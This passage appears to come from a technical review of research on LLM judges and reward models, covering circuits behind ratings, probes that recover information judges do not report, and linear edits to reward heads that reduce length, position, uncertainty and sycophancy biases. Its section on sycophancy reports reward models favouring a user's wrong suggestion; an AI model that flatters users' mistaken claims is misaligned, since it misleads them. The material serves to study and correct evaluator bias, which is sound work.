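That late layer may mark when the model prepares to write a number, rather than when it judges the summary's quality. In Themis, the probabilities of all five ratings are close to zero until about layer 22, so before then the hidden state isn't in a form that produces any rating. The judgement could already exist in another form, especially since information about the error reaches the last token by layer 15. Repeating the analysis with a yes/no prompt would help separate the judgement from the answer format. If the judgement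 forms before the format matters, the early stages should look the same with both prompts.

### What training a judge changes

Vasava and Jiang also ran the analysis on Llama 3 8B without the additional training that produced Themis.

| Measurement | Llama 3 8B | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Average MLP effect at the last token, below layer 15 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Average MLP effect at the last token, layer 15 and above | 0.131 | 0.151 |
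| Layer where the rating emerges | 28 | 26 |

The base model already sends information to the last token around layer 13, and its rating emerges late and abruptly. Judge training seems mainly to have made the early MLP layers contribute much less at the last token, which separates the two stages more clearly, and made the rating emerge two layers sooner. Training therefore appears to have adapted an existing process rather than built a new one. Prometheus has no equivalent control, so the same may not be true of Mistral 7B.

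The base model also changed its rating for only about 39% of the errors, well below Themis's rate. Vasava and Jiang include only pairs in which the error changed the rating in their comparison. The tests at the altered word required the expected rating to move by at least 0.05 points, which it did for roughly 25% to 40% of readability errors and 50% to 70% of accuracy errors. The circuit therefore describes how judges respond to errors they detect. It can't explain why they miss so many others, which is often the more important failure.

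### Which biases the circuits explain

The circuits are most relevant to inconsistency between answer formats. Rating and label prompts use partly different components, and activity from one format often doesn't work in the other, so a developer shouldn't assume that "Yes" corresponds to a particular score. It is safer to use one format throughout, or to collect both kinds of answer on a sample of texts and find the score at which the judge starts to say "Yes". The scale matters too, and *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Developers can also read a score from the judge's hidden states, which sometimes matches human judgements better than the written answer does.

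Vasava and Jiang's results also help explain why judges penalize some errors more than others. Themis typically rated a summary with a swapped name 2 out of 5 and a summary with a wrong tense 4 out of 5, and these differences appeared only once the rating had emerged. A swapped name usually matters more than a wrong tense, so penalizing it more isn't necessarily a bias.

Neither study explains judges' preferences for length, formatting, position or their own answers. The judges in both studies never choose between two answers, so position bias can't appear, and the paired texts differ in quality or correctness rather than in a surface cue. Xu and colleagues found bias directions for such cues, but nobody has yet connected those directions to these circuits.

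Better agreement between formats wouldn't remove these biases either. A judge that overvalues length could give the long egg answer 5 out of 5 and also answer "Yes" when asked whether it is helpful. To find where length enters the judgement, an analyst could run the same circuit search on pairs of answers that differ only in padding. If the edges it found ran through the shared evaluator, changing the answer format would probably leave the bias in place. If they ran mainly through the rating branch, a yes/no prompt might reduce it.

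## What judges represent but do not report

When a judge picks the wrong answer, it may lack the information needed to pick the right one, or its hidden states may contain that information without the verdict reflecting it. The shared evaluator circuit makes the second possibility plausible, since some of the judging seems to happen before the output stage. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for unreported information in 64 open-weight evaluators (models anyone can download and inspect) using 14 datasets. They were 50 judges that write verdicts, nine reward models, and five judges too large for experiments on their internals.

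### Verdicts and probes on misleading pairs

The main test uses the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, where the more appealing answer is the worse one by design. The figures in every row except the last are averages over the 50 judges.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 48.3% |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Probe on hidden states | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing surface cues | 68.6% |
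| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |

Averaging over both orders lowers the judges' accuracy towards 50%, because verdicts that depend on position are right about half the time. To build the probe, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on both orders, compressed its hidden states to 48 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to the human labels. They tested the probe on held-out pairs and did not change the judge.

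The comparison favours the probe because it is trained on human labels for this benchmark and the judge is not. Reversing every averaged verdict would score 54.4%. But labels can't explain the whole gap. A simpler probe, which uses only how strongly each layer supports each verdict, reached 73.8% with all the layers and 58.2% with only the last. The earlier layers therefore contain information about the human labels that is missing from the last layer's support for each verdict.

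### What remains after length

Always choosing the shorter answer scores well on this benchmark because the appealing but worse answers are usually longer. A probe could therefore score well by detecting length in the hidden states and favoring shorter answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram used several controls to test for this.

The shuffled-label control repeated the whole procedure with the human labels assigned to random pairs. These labels have no connection to the answers, so a score well above 50% would reveal a flaw in the method. The score was 50.7%.

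To remove surface cues, they measured nine properties, including length, position and formatting. They used these properties in a linear regression to predict each number the probe reads, then gave the probe only what was left after subtracting the prediction. For example, if a number tends to rise by 0.2 for every 100 extra words, and one answer is 300 words longer than the other, they subtract 0.6. The probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, so nearly half its advantage over guessing depended on surface cues. The probe still did better than guessing for all 50 judges.

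Linear regression removes only linear relationships, though, so some information about which answer is longer can survive, and that is all the rule of choosing the shorter answer needs. A separate test on length-balanced pairs addresses this. The probe scored 68.4% on them, almost the same as after the subtraction, while the averaged verdict scored 48.2%. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining signal. The result also suggests that length isn't the only reason the judges fail, since their verdicts were still near chance when it no longer misled them.

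The probe may still use cues that nobody measured, such as a confident tone, and it seems to learn a lot that is specific to one benchmark. A probe's score fell 29 points when it was moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2. Training on pooled datasets raised the score on a new dataset by only three points.

The earlier paper *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of a general signal. Its probes use contrast pairs. The judge reads two summaries followed by a statement such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1", then the same text ending in "Choice 2". Subtracting one final hidden state from the other removes what the two prompts share. After a correction for the average difference between the tokens "1" and "2", much of what remains should reflect which statement fits the summaries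 better.

Maiya and colleagues trained one kind of probe on human labels and another without labels. The second kind uses the direction along which the differences vary most, though a person still has to decide which end means "better". Even the probes without labels agreed with people more than the judges' order-averaged verdicts did, in every case except with the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B.

The probes trained without labels also transferred better to new datasets. On a set of news summaries, Llama 3.1 70B's probe had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.77 whichever of five other datasets it was trained on, while the probes trained with labels scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Training with labels seems to make a probe fit the peculiarities of its data, which may also be why Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes transfer poorly.

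Maiya and colleagues also trained probes on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones. Accuracy fell for both the probes and the judge's verdicts, but for Llama 3.1 70B the probes' accuracy fell less on all but one adversarial subset. These probes weren't trained on adversarial pairs, so they couldn't have learned from them that shorter answers win. This makes their advantage harder to attribute to length.

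### Three claims about internal information

Suppose a judge picks the long egg answer for a cook who wants one number, while a probe on the judge's hidden states correctly predicts that people prefer the short one. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about a case like this:

1. **Decodability:** a probe can predict the human preference from the judge's hidden states.
2. **Causal influence:** changing the hidden states changes the verdict.
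3. **Causal use:** the judge relied on the information that the probe reads when it formed its verdict.

They establish the first two and leave the third open. The probes support the first. For the second, they ran 41 judges on pairs of answers and, at the token where the judge gives its verdict, replaced the hidden state with the one from a run with the answers swapped. In the median judge, this usually changed the verdict when done at about 58% of the way through the layers or later. The logit lens did not reveal the verdict until about 91%. They tested only ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, so these percentages are approximate.

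The two results don't establish the third claim. The patch replaces the whole hidden state at that token, including everything the probe doesn't use, so it can't show that the part the probe does use has any influence. The depth at which patching starts to work also has almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a judge gains from a probe.

Maiya and colleagues tested something closer to the third claim. They removed the probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer:

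x′ = x − [(x · p)/(p · p)] p

where x is the hidden state and p is the probe's direction. If the judge relied on that direction, its verdicts should have become worse. In five models, the F1 score changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges don't use the features their probes find.

However, the edit may have left the same information in place along other directions. The probes also read the hidden state after the choice has appeared in the text, so they may detect whether a finished statement looks right, which may not be how the judge chooses. It is therefore too early to say that a judge "knew" the right answer.

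### Removing position and length bias

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the components behind two biases. For position bias, they ranked the attention heads and ablated the top ones, which reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the heads aren't specific to one set of questions. Much of the bias remained, and presumably comes from other components.

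They trained a probe to read length from the hidden states and removed the direction it found. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with human labels didn't change.

Removing the direction removed the bias, so the explanation was right in a practical sense, but the judge became no more accurate. Someone who acts on a correct explanation may therefore remove a bias without giving the judge a better basis for its verdicts. Suppose length decides 20 of a judge's 100 verdicts, and the longer answer is better in ten of those 20 pairs. If the edited judge settles those pairs by tone, which is equally uninformative here, it still gets about ten right, although some individual verdicts change.

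Whether such an edit is worthwhile therefore depends on its purpose. A developer who uses the judge as a reward may want it because it weakens the incentive to pad answers, but someone who wants more accurate verdicts gains nothing. Developers should measure both length bias and agreement with people, because measuring only length bias would make the edit look like a complete success, and measuring only agreement would make the explanation look wrong. Soumik found the reverse pattern in Claude, which agreed more with people after a change of procedure that didn't reduce its biases.

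It is also hard to find the right components to edit. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, calculates how much each component's addition to the hidden state favours one verdict at the output. It takes little compute because it needs no interventions. But Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of only 0.31 between its ranking of components and the ranking from removing them. The most important layer was typically layer 30 according to attribution and layer 18 according to removal.

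The reason is that 82% of the biased effect was indirect. In the egg example, one head might detect that the second answer is longer, and a later MLP layer might convert that signal into a preference for the second answer. Direct attribution assigns the whole effect to the MLP layer and none to the head, even though removing the head would remove the preference. Attribution patching, which circuit searches use, estimates indirect effects, but with some error.

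### The surface-confound score

The probe's advantage varies widely between benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram predict it with a surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers. A score of 50% means that length does not predict which answer people prefer. The table uses the simpler probe, which reads each layer's support for the verdict.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
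|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

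The score's rank correlation with the probe's gain over the plain verdict is 0.90, with or without adjusting for the judges' accuracy on each benchmark. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. On the last four benchmarks, though, the probe does about as well as averaging the verdict over both orders, which needs no labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe only when the score is above roughly 75%.

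The correlation is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. The probe learns from human labels and can detect length, so it should gain most where length predicts those labels, even if it detects nothing else. A better test would compare the score with the gain that remains after removing surface cues on all eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that some signal remained on four of them. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface properties alone predicted 98.0% of the labels, and with those properties removed, the probe still did 8.6 points better than it did with shuffled labels.

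Length alone also beats this probe on the two benchmarks with the highest scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that a length rule would make a poor judge, because it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and fails where length is uninformative. That is fair, but their probe also needs labels from the benchmark it scores.

The score is still worth computing as a check on the benchmark. If length alone predicts 96% of the labels, you can't tell from a high score whether a judge is good or has only learned to choose by length.

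### The conflict over single-answer scoring

In single-answer scoring, there is no other answer that could be longer or come first. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore expected hidden states to offer no advantage. They tested this on two sets of answers in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 human scores from each. The table shows average correlations with the human scores.

| Dataset | Judge's score | Best single layer | Probe |
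|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | −0.006 | −0.005 | +0.017 |
| Pariksha | +0.013 | +0.003 | −0.053 |

The probe gave no advantage. But the judges' own scores were unrelated to the human ones, so the output didn't already contain everything useful. The judges may have been unable to do the task, or 80 examples may have been too few to train a probe.

Two other studies found that hidden states do help with single answers. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in a different paper called *Beyond the Surface*, applied the logit lens at every layer and combined the results. If zₗ is the list of raw values that layer l gives to the possible scores, and wₗ is the weight of that layer, then

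P(s) = softmax(Σₗ wₗzₗ)ₛ

The softmax turns the combined values into probabilities, and the final score is the expected rating under those probabilities. The layers can have equal weights, or weights fitted to a small set of human scores. The researchers fitted the weights once for each model and used them on all three benchmarks. The table gives average rank correlations with human scores.

| Judge | Most likely score | Expected score, last layer | All layers, equal weights | All layers, fitted weights |
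|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

Some of the gain comes from replacing whole-number scores with expected scores, which needs only the last layer. This change accounts for about three quarters of the gain for Mistral Small 24B. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, most or all of the gain comes from the other layers.

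The second study is *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, by Haldar, Cho and colleagues. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B scored 1,600 news summaries from SummEval on four criteria. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the judge's own hidden state just before each rating, rather than on a separate model's embeddings.

They kept the features that were active disproportionately often on either the summaries experts had rated well or the ones they had rated badly. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion for Gemma and 44 to 75 for Qwen. When they shuffled the expert ratings, only about 2 to 6 features passed. The features also depended on the criterion. Two sets of Gemma features chosen from different halves of the data overlapped by 86% when chosen for the same criterion and 62% when chosen for different ones, so the judge seems to represent more than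 a general impression of quality.

Haldar and colleagues then trained probes to predict the expert ratings. The table shows agreement on held-out summaries as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement. The middle column shows a control probe, trained the same way but given only the probabilities the judge assigns to the five possible ratings.

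| Judge and criterion | Reported score | Probe on rating probabilities | Probe on selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 |
| Gemma, relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
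| Qwen, relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The feature probes beat the reported score in seven of eight cases, although the differences for relevance are small enough to be uncertain. The fluency result is the most striking, but training on the rating probabilities alone closes 82% of the gap for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, so most of the gap comes from how the judges use the scale.

The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the judges usually gave lower scores. The judges' prompt asked for correct capitalisation, and the summaries are all in lower case, so the judges may have applied the instructions more literally than the experts did. Their expected scores still correlated positively with the experts' ratings, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30, so "negative agreement" doesn't mean that the judges preferred badly written summaries.

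The other criteria are better evidence that judges represent information they don't report. On coherence, the feature probes beat both the reported score and the probe on rating probabilities by at least 0.09 for each judge. Length and 12 other surface properties don't explain this gap, since a probe trained on them reached only 0.138.

This challenges the surface-confound score as a guide to when hidden states are useful. Mukherjee and Sitaram allow for such cases. They argue that hidden states should help wherever the output stage introduces the error, and that surface cues are only one source of error, with poorly calibrated scores being another. This explanation could reconcile all three studies, but it makes few predictions until somebody independently measures the error from the output stage. The null result is also the weakest of the three, because the judges' scores in that study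 had no relation to human scores.

Features can predict a judgement without explaining it. Automatic descriptions exist for 113 of Gemma's 140 selected features, and the largest groups concern numbers (36) and code (21). Few concern writing quality. The number features may be active because the judge is about to write a rating. The descriptions come from general web text, so they may miss what the features do during judging. Haldar and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, which puts it at the first of the three levels of claim.

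### Using what the probe reads

A probe can be useful even if the judge never used the information the probe extracts. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled pairs of answers in three ways, using the judge's verdicts, the probe's predictions and human labels. They trained a small model on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation, then tested on held-out pairs whether it favoured the answer people preferred.

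| Pairs and size of trained model | Judge's labels | Probe's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |

The probe's labels are much better than the judge's on LLMBar. But always choosing the shorter answer would score about 80% there, so the small model may have learned little more than to favour short answers, which could do harm elsewhere. Training another copy of the small model on labels that always favour the shorter answer would show how much the probe adds.

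A probe isn't always the best use of human labels. Across four judges and three benchmarks, the judges' own verdicts were right 55.0% of the time. With 256 labels, probes reached 63.4% and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights in the judge, reached 72.4%. In a separate test with 3,349 labels, a 24B judge scored 70.0% on its own, 75.3% with a probe, and 65.9% after all its weights were retrained. The researchers used standard settings for the retraining and don't claim that a probe would beat a well-tuned version. The probe is attractive in practice because it learns only 41 numbers and leaves the judge unchanged.

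The probe can also help decide which cases to send to a person. On LLMBar, the judges tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, while the probe's confidence was a good guide to its own accuracy. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe's confidence was slightly less useful than the judge's.

Probes can compete with much stronger judges on some tasks. *JudgeBreak* compares methods in 95 settings, from creative writing to safety. Probes on Qwen3 32B averaged 78.1% accuracy, against 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge, although they came first in only 43 settings. The GPT-5.4 judge was given no training examples, and optimising its prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks. On data where annotators disagreed about quality, such as preferences collected across cultures, no method exceeded 57%.

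## Correcting evaluators by editing their internals

Reward models are the easiest evaluators to repair from the inside, because their score comes from one small final step. The model turns a prompt and an answer into a last hidden state h, and the reward head, a list of weights w, converts it into the score:

r = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and b is a constant. Whatever the model represents about an answer's length or tone can affect the score only through w. A developer who knows which direction in h carries a bias can therefore change w and leave the rest of the model alone. Editing w takes much less computing than retraining on altered answers, as *RewardExplainer* does. It also changes the score itself, whereas HUB-J's regression corrects verdicts afterwards and a debiasing prompt only instructs the judge to behave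 differently.

### How removing a direction changes the scores

If p is the bias direction, scaled to length 1, the edited weights are

w′ = w − α(w · p)p

When α is 1, the score no longer depends on p. A smaller α removes part of the dependence, and a larger α makes the model penalise what it used to reward.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the first for quality and the second for length, and the weights are (2, 1). The table shows the scores of three egg answers before and after two different edits.

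| Answer | Hidden state | Original, w = (2, 1) | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct time | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Long, wrong time | (2, 4) | 8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Long, correct time and useful extras | (4, 4) | 12 | 8 | 0.8 |

The original model ranks the long wrong answer above the short correct one. Removing the pure length direction changes the weights to (2, 0) and puts all three answers in the right order.

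The direction in the last column overlaps with quality. An analyst could easily get it by averaging the difference between long and short answers in a sample where the long ones also tended to be better. Removing it reduces the weight on quality to 0.8, less than half its former value, and changes the weight on length to −0.6. The model now penalises length, and the most useful answer scores below the short one.

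### Biases that a linear edit reduced

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this edit on five reward models. Four are recent and built on Llama 3.1 or Qwen3, and the fifth is older and built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They estimated p as the difference between the average hidden states of answers with and without a property. They then removed p from the hidden state, which gives exactly the same scores as removing it from the weights.

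The test for length bias paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either concise or nearly three times as long as the concise version. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer: before → after | Verbose correct answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
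| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Only DeBERTa favoured long answers. The newer models more often rejected correct answers for being wordy, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. The edit narrowed the gap in all five models. But DeBERTa had been judging the verbose pairs correctly only because it favoured long answers, and without that preference it did no better than chance on them. Mukherjee and Sitaram's length edit similarly removed a bias without improving agreement with people.

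All five models were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced how often it beat a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average, and the edit brought this penalty close to zero. Before the edit, Skywork-Qwen-8B almost always preferred the version of the correct answer without this phrase on MMLU, a set of exam questions. After the edit, this preference varied with whether the model ranked the answers correctly. It preferred the version without the phrase 69.6% of the time on questions where it ranked them correctly, and 49.7% of the time on questions where it ranked them incorrectly.

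The right edit strength depends on the model. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how strongly a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it got the question right. The full edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half the edit left it unchanged. This resembles the overlap in the egg example, because Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confidence already carried information about correctness, and the full edit removed much of it.

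Fein and colleagues also report a position bias in reward models. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so position here means the correct option's place in a list of options within the question. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points, and the edit cut it to 4.3. It fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and didn't fall at all for Skywork-Llama-8B. On these questions, only the DeBERTa result clearly supports Fein and colleagues' claim that a linear edit can remove position bias.

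The edits barely changed general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1% before any edit and 69.3% with the length, position and uncertainty edits combined.

A more practical test is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes many answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, since the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, four of the five edited models chose answers that beat the original model's choices slightly more than half the time, after an adjustment for length. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose edited version won 46.2% of the time. The edit made this model's choices worse even though it brought the correlation between length and score closer to zero,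 as intended.

### Biases that resisted the edit

Fein and colleagues found two biases that they consider too complex for a linear edit. One is sycophancy, which they test by having the user suggest an answer. Even on questions that a reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion, it favored a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

Their edit removes the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the edit lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the model's agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

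The edit clearly reduced agreement, so this doesn't show that agreement is too complex for one direction. But the direction represents agreement in general, and a developer wants to remove only agreement with false claims. That would require a direction that distinguishes agreement with false claims from other agreement, which linear classifiers mostly struggled to find, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.77.

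The other bias that resisted correction concerns the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37. All five reward models, including those built on Llama, gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B. The study did not control for quality, so answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B may simply have been better.

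The division into simple and complex biases is less clear than it looks. To support it, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect each bias, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier. By this test, style looks about as removable as length. For style, the AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, so one direction held most of the signal. For length, a supposedly simple bias, the AUC was still 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B after removal.

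### Learning from the model's mistakes

An edit can also start from a reward model's mistakes instead of a named property. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used pairs in which a reward model had preferred a flawed answer to a good one, with flaws such as invented authority and missing caveats. For each of the three or four kinds of flaw that a model handled worst, they averaged the difference in hidden states between the flawed and good answers to get a direction. They then removed all these directions from the reward head together.

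Across eight reward models, this editing raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points, compared with 7.4 points for the better of two fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on other flaws mostly held up, though it fell by nearly two points in one model.

The best strength was above 1 for every model and reached 2.5 for one of them, so the edited models penalise the directions instead of ignoring them. The benchmark can't show whether this penalty is too strong, because the answer containing the flaw is always the wrong choice.

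### BiasReducer: choosing edits for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, also edit the reward head, but choose different edits for different data. They start with seven named attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The method has three steps:

1. **Represent the attributes.** A network similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the difference between two answers' hidden states as a list of features, and training reserves one feature for each attribute. For length, the feature has to follow differences in word count and move the right way when a rewriter lengthens or shortens an answer. Another feature absorbs changes that all rewrites have in common.
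2. **Prepare an edit for each attribute.** The direction C is the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's feature, which shows how the hidden state tends to change as the feature rises. The edit is w′ = w − λ[(w · C)/(C · C)]C, the same subtraction as before with strength λ. From 12 strengths up to 2, the method takes the one that changes the scores most without costing more than two points of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.
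3. **Choose edits for new data.** The method ranks attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. It needs the new answers but not the human preferences. One version applies only the top edit, while the other combines up to four.

All three benchmarks set style against quality. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer has the plainer style. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs from real votes in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The third consists of seven JudgeBiasBench tests, which add attractive cues to worse answers.

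The table shows average accuracy over five reward models. The first baseline trains the reward model further on extra preference pairs built from the original data, following an earlier method, RRM. The second trains it on rewritten answers that change the named attributes.

| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
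| RRM-style training | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Training on rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The combined edits improved on the original models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. They beat both baselines on average, though RRM-style training did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

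On two of the three benchmarks, choosing edits for each dataset worked better than using the same edit everywhere. For the fixed edit, Liu and colleagues used the one that worked best on the original preference data. It gained 5.6 points less than BiasReducer's single chosen edit on Arena-StyleConflict and 5.0 points less on JudgeBiasBench. On RM-Bench-Hard, the fixed edit gained slightly more, 6.6 points compared with 6.2.

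These benchmarks can't distinguish a model that is unaffected by style from one that penalizes it. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, so an edit that turns a preference for length into a penalty can appear to correct the bias very well. For one reward model, the length edit on this benchmark had a strength of 1.5, which goes past neutral. The two-point limit on ordinary pairs and a test in which Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model to train two small language models both offer some protection.

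| Trained model | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 291 |

The edited reward produced less padding at similar or better quality, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 prompts. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores, but it covers only RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that gained most on Arena-StyleConflict.

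### Whether sparse autoencoders help with known biases

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The paper's original title, still cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), stated this more bluntly, as an instruction not to use SAEs to act on known concepts.

The argument is that how well SAEs have done depends on whether researchers already know the concept they are interested in. When they do, and want to detect it or steer a model towards it, simple methods tend to work better. In one evaluation of 113 detection tasks, a classifier on SAE features did no better than one on the hidden states. In another evaluation, prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model better than SAE features did. SAEs have done well when the task is to find an unknown concept, as when Movva and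 colleagues looked for whatever predicted human preferences.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts than to acting on known ones. First, an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original hidden state. Second, a feature that misses some examples of its concept matters less in discovery, because once it has suggested the concept, a researcher can label the texts directly and stop using the feature. In steering, every miss weakens the result. They acknowledge that SAEs have had some success with known concepts too.

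BiasReducer's comparisons mostly support Peng and colleagues, even though the method looks like a counterexample because it uses an SAE-style network to act on seven attributes that its designers chose in advance. The table shows how well each attribute's feature tracked the measured attribute and the average gain with up to four edits.

| Version | Correlation with attribute | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
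|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.55 | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| Without attribute measurements | 0.17 | +7.1 | +13.7 | +2.8 |
| Ordinary SAE, features matched to attributes afterwards | 0.26 | +5.0 | +7.4 | +1.1 |

An ordinary SAE did much worse than one trained with the attributes. The direction of editing mattered even more. An SAE reconstructs the hidden state using a direction for each feature, and researchers often steer along these directions. Editing along the SAE's own direction gained only about half a point on each benchmark, while a single edit along the covariance direction gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks.

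Labelled examples and a covariance made the difference, and neither requires an SAE. If the length feature were 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, C would point in the same direction as Fein and colleagues' difference of averages. Liu and colleagues compare BiasReducer with two training methods but not with either of the earlier edits, so it isn't clear that the SAE adds anything. Computing the covariance directly from word counts and other measurements would help test this.

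BiasReducer also can't discover a bias outside its seven attributes, such as the preference for triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found. A developer could use an SAE to find other possible biases, as Wedgwood and colleagues did, confirm them with rewrites, and then estimate the edit from labelled examples.

### Whether the explanation has to be right

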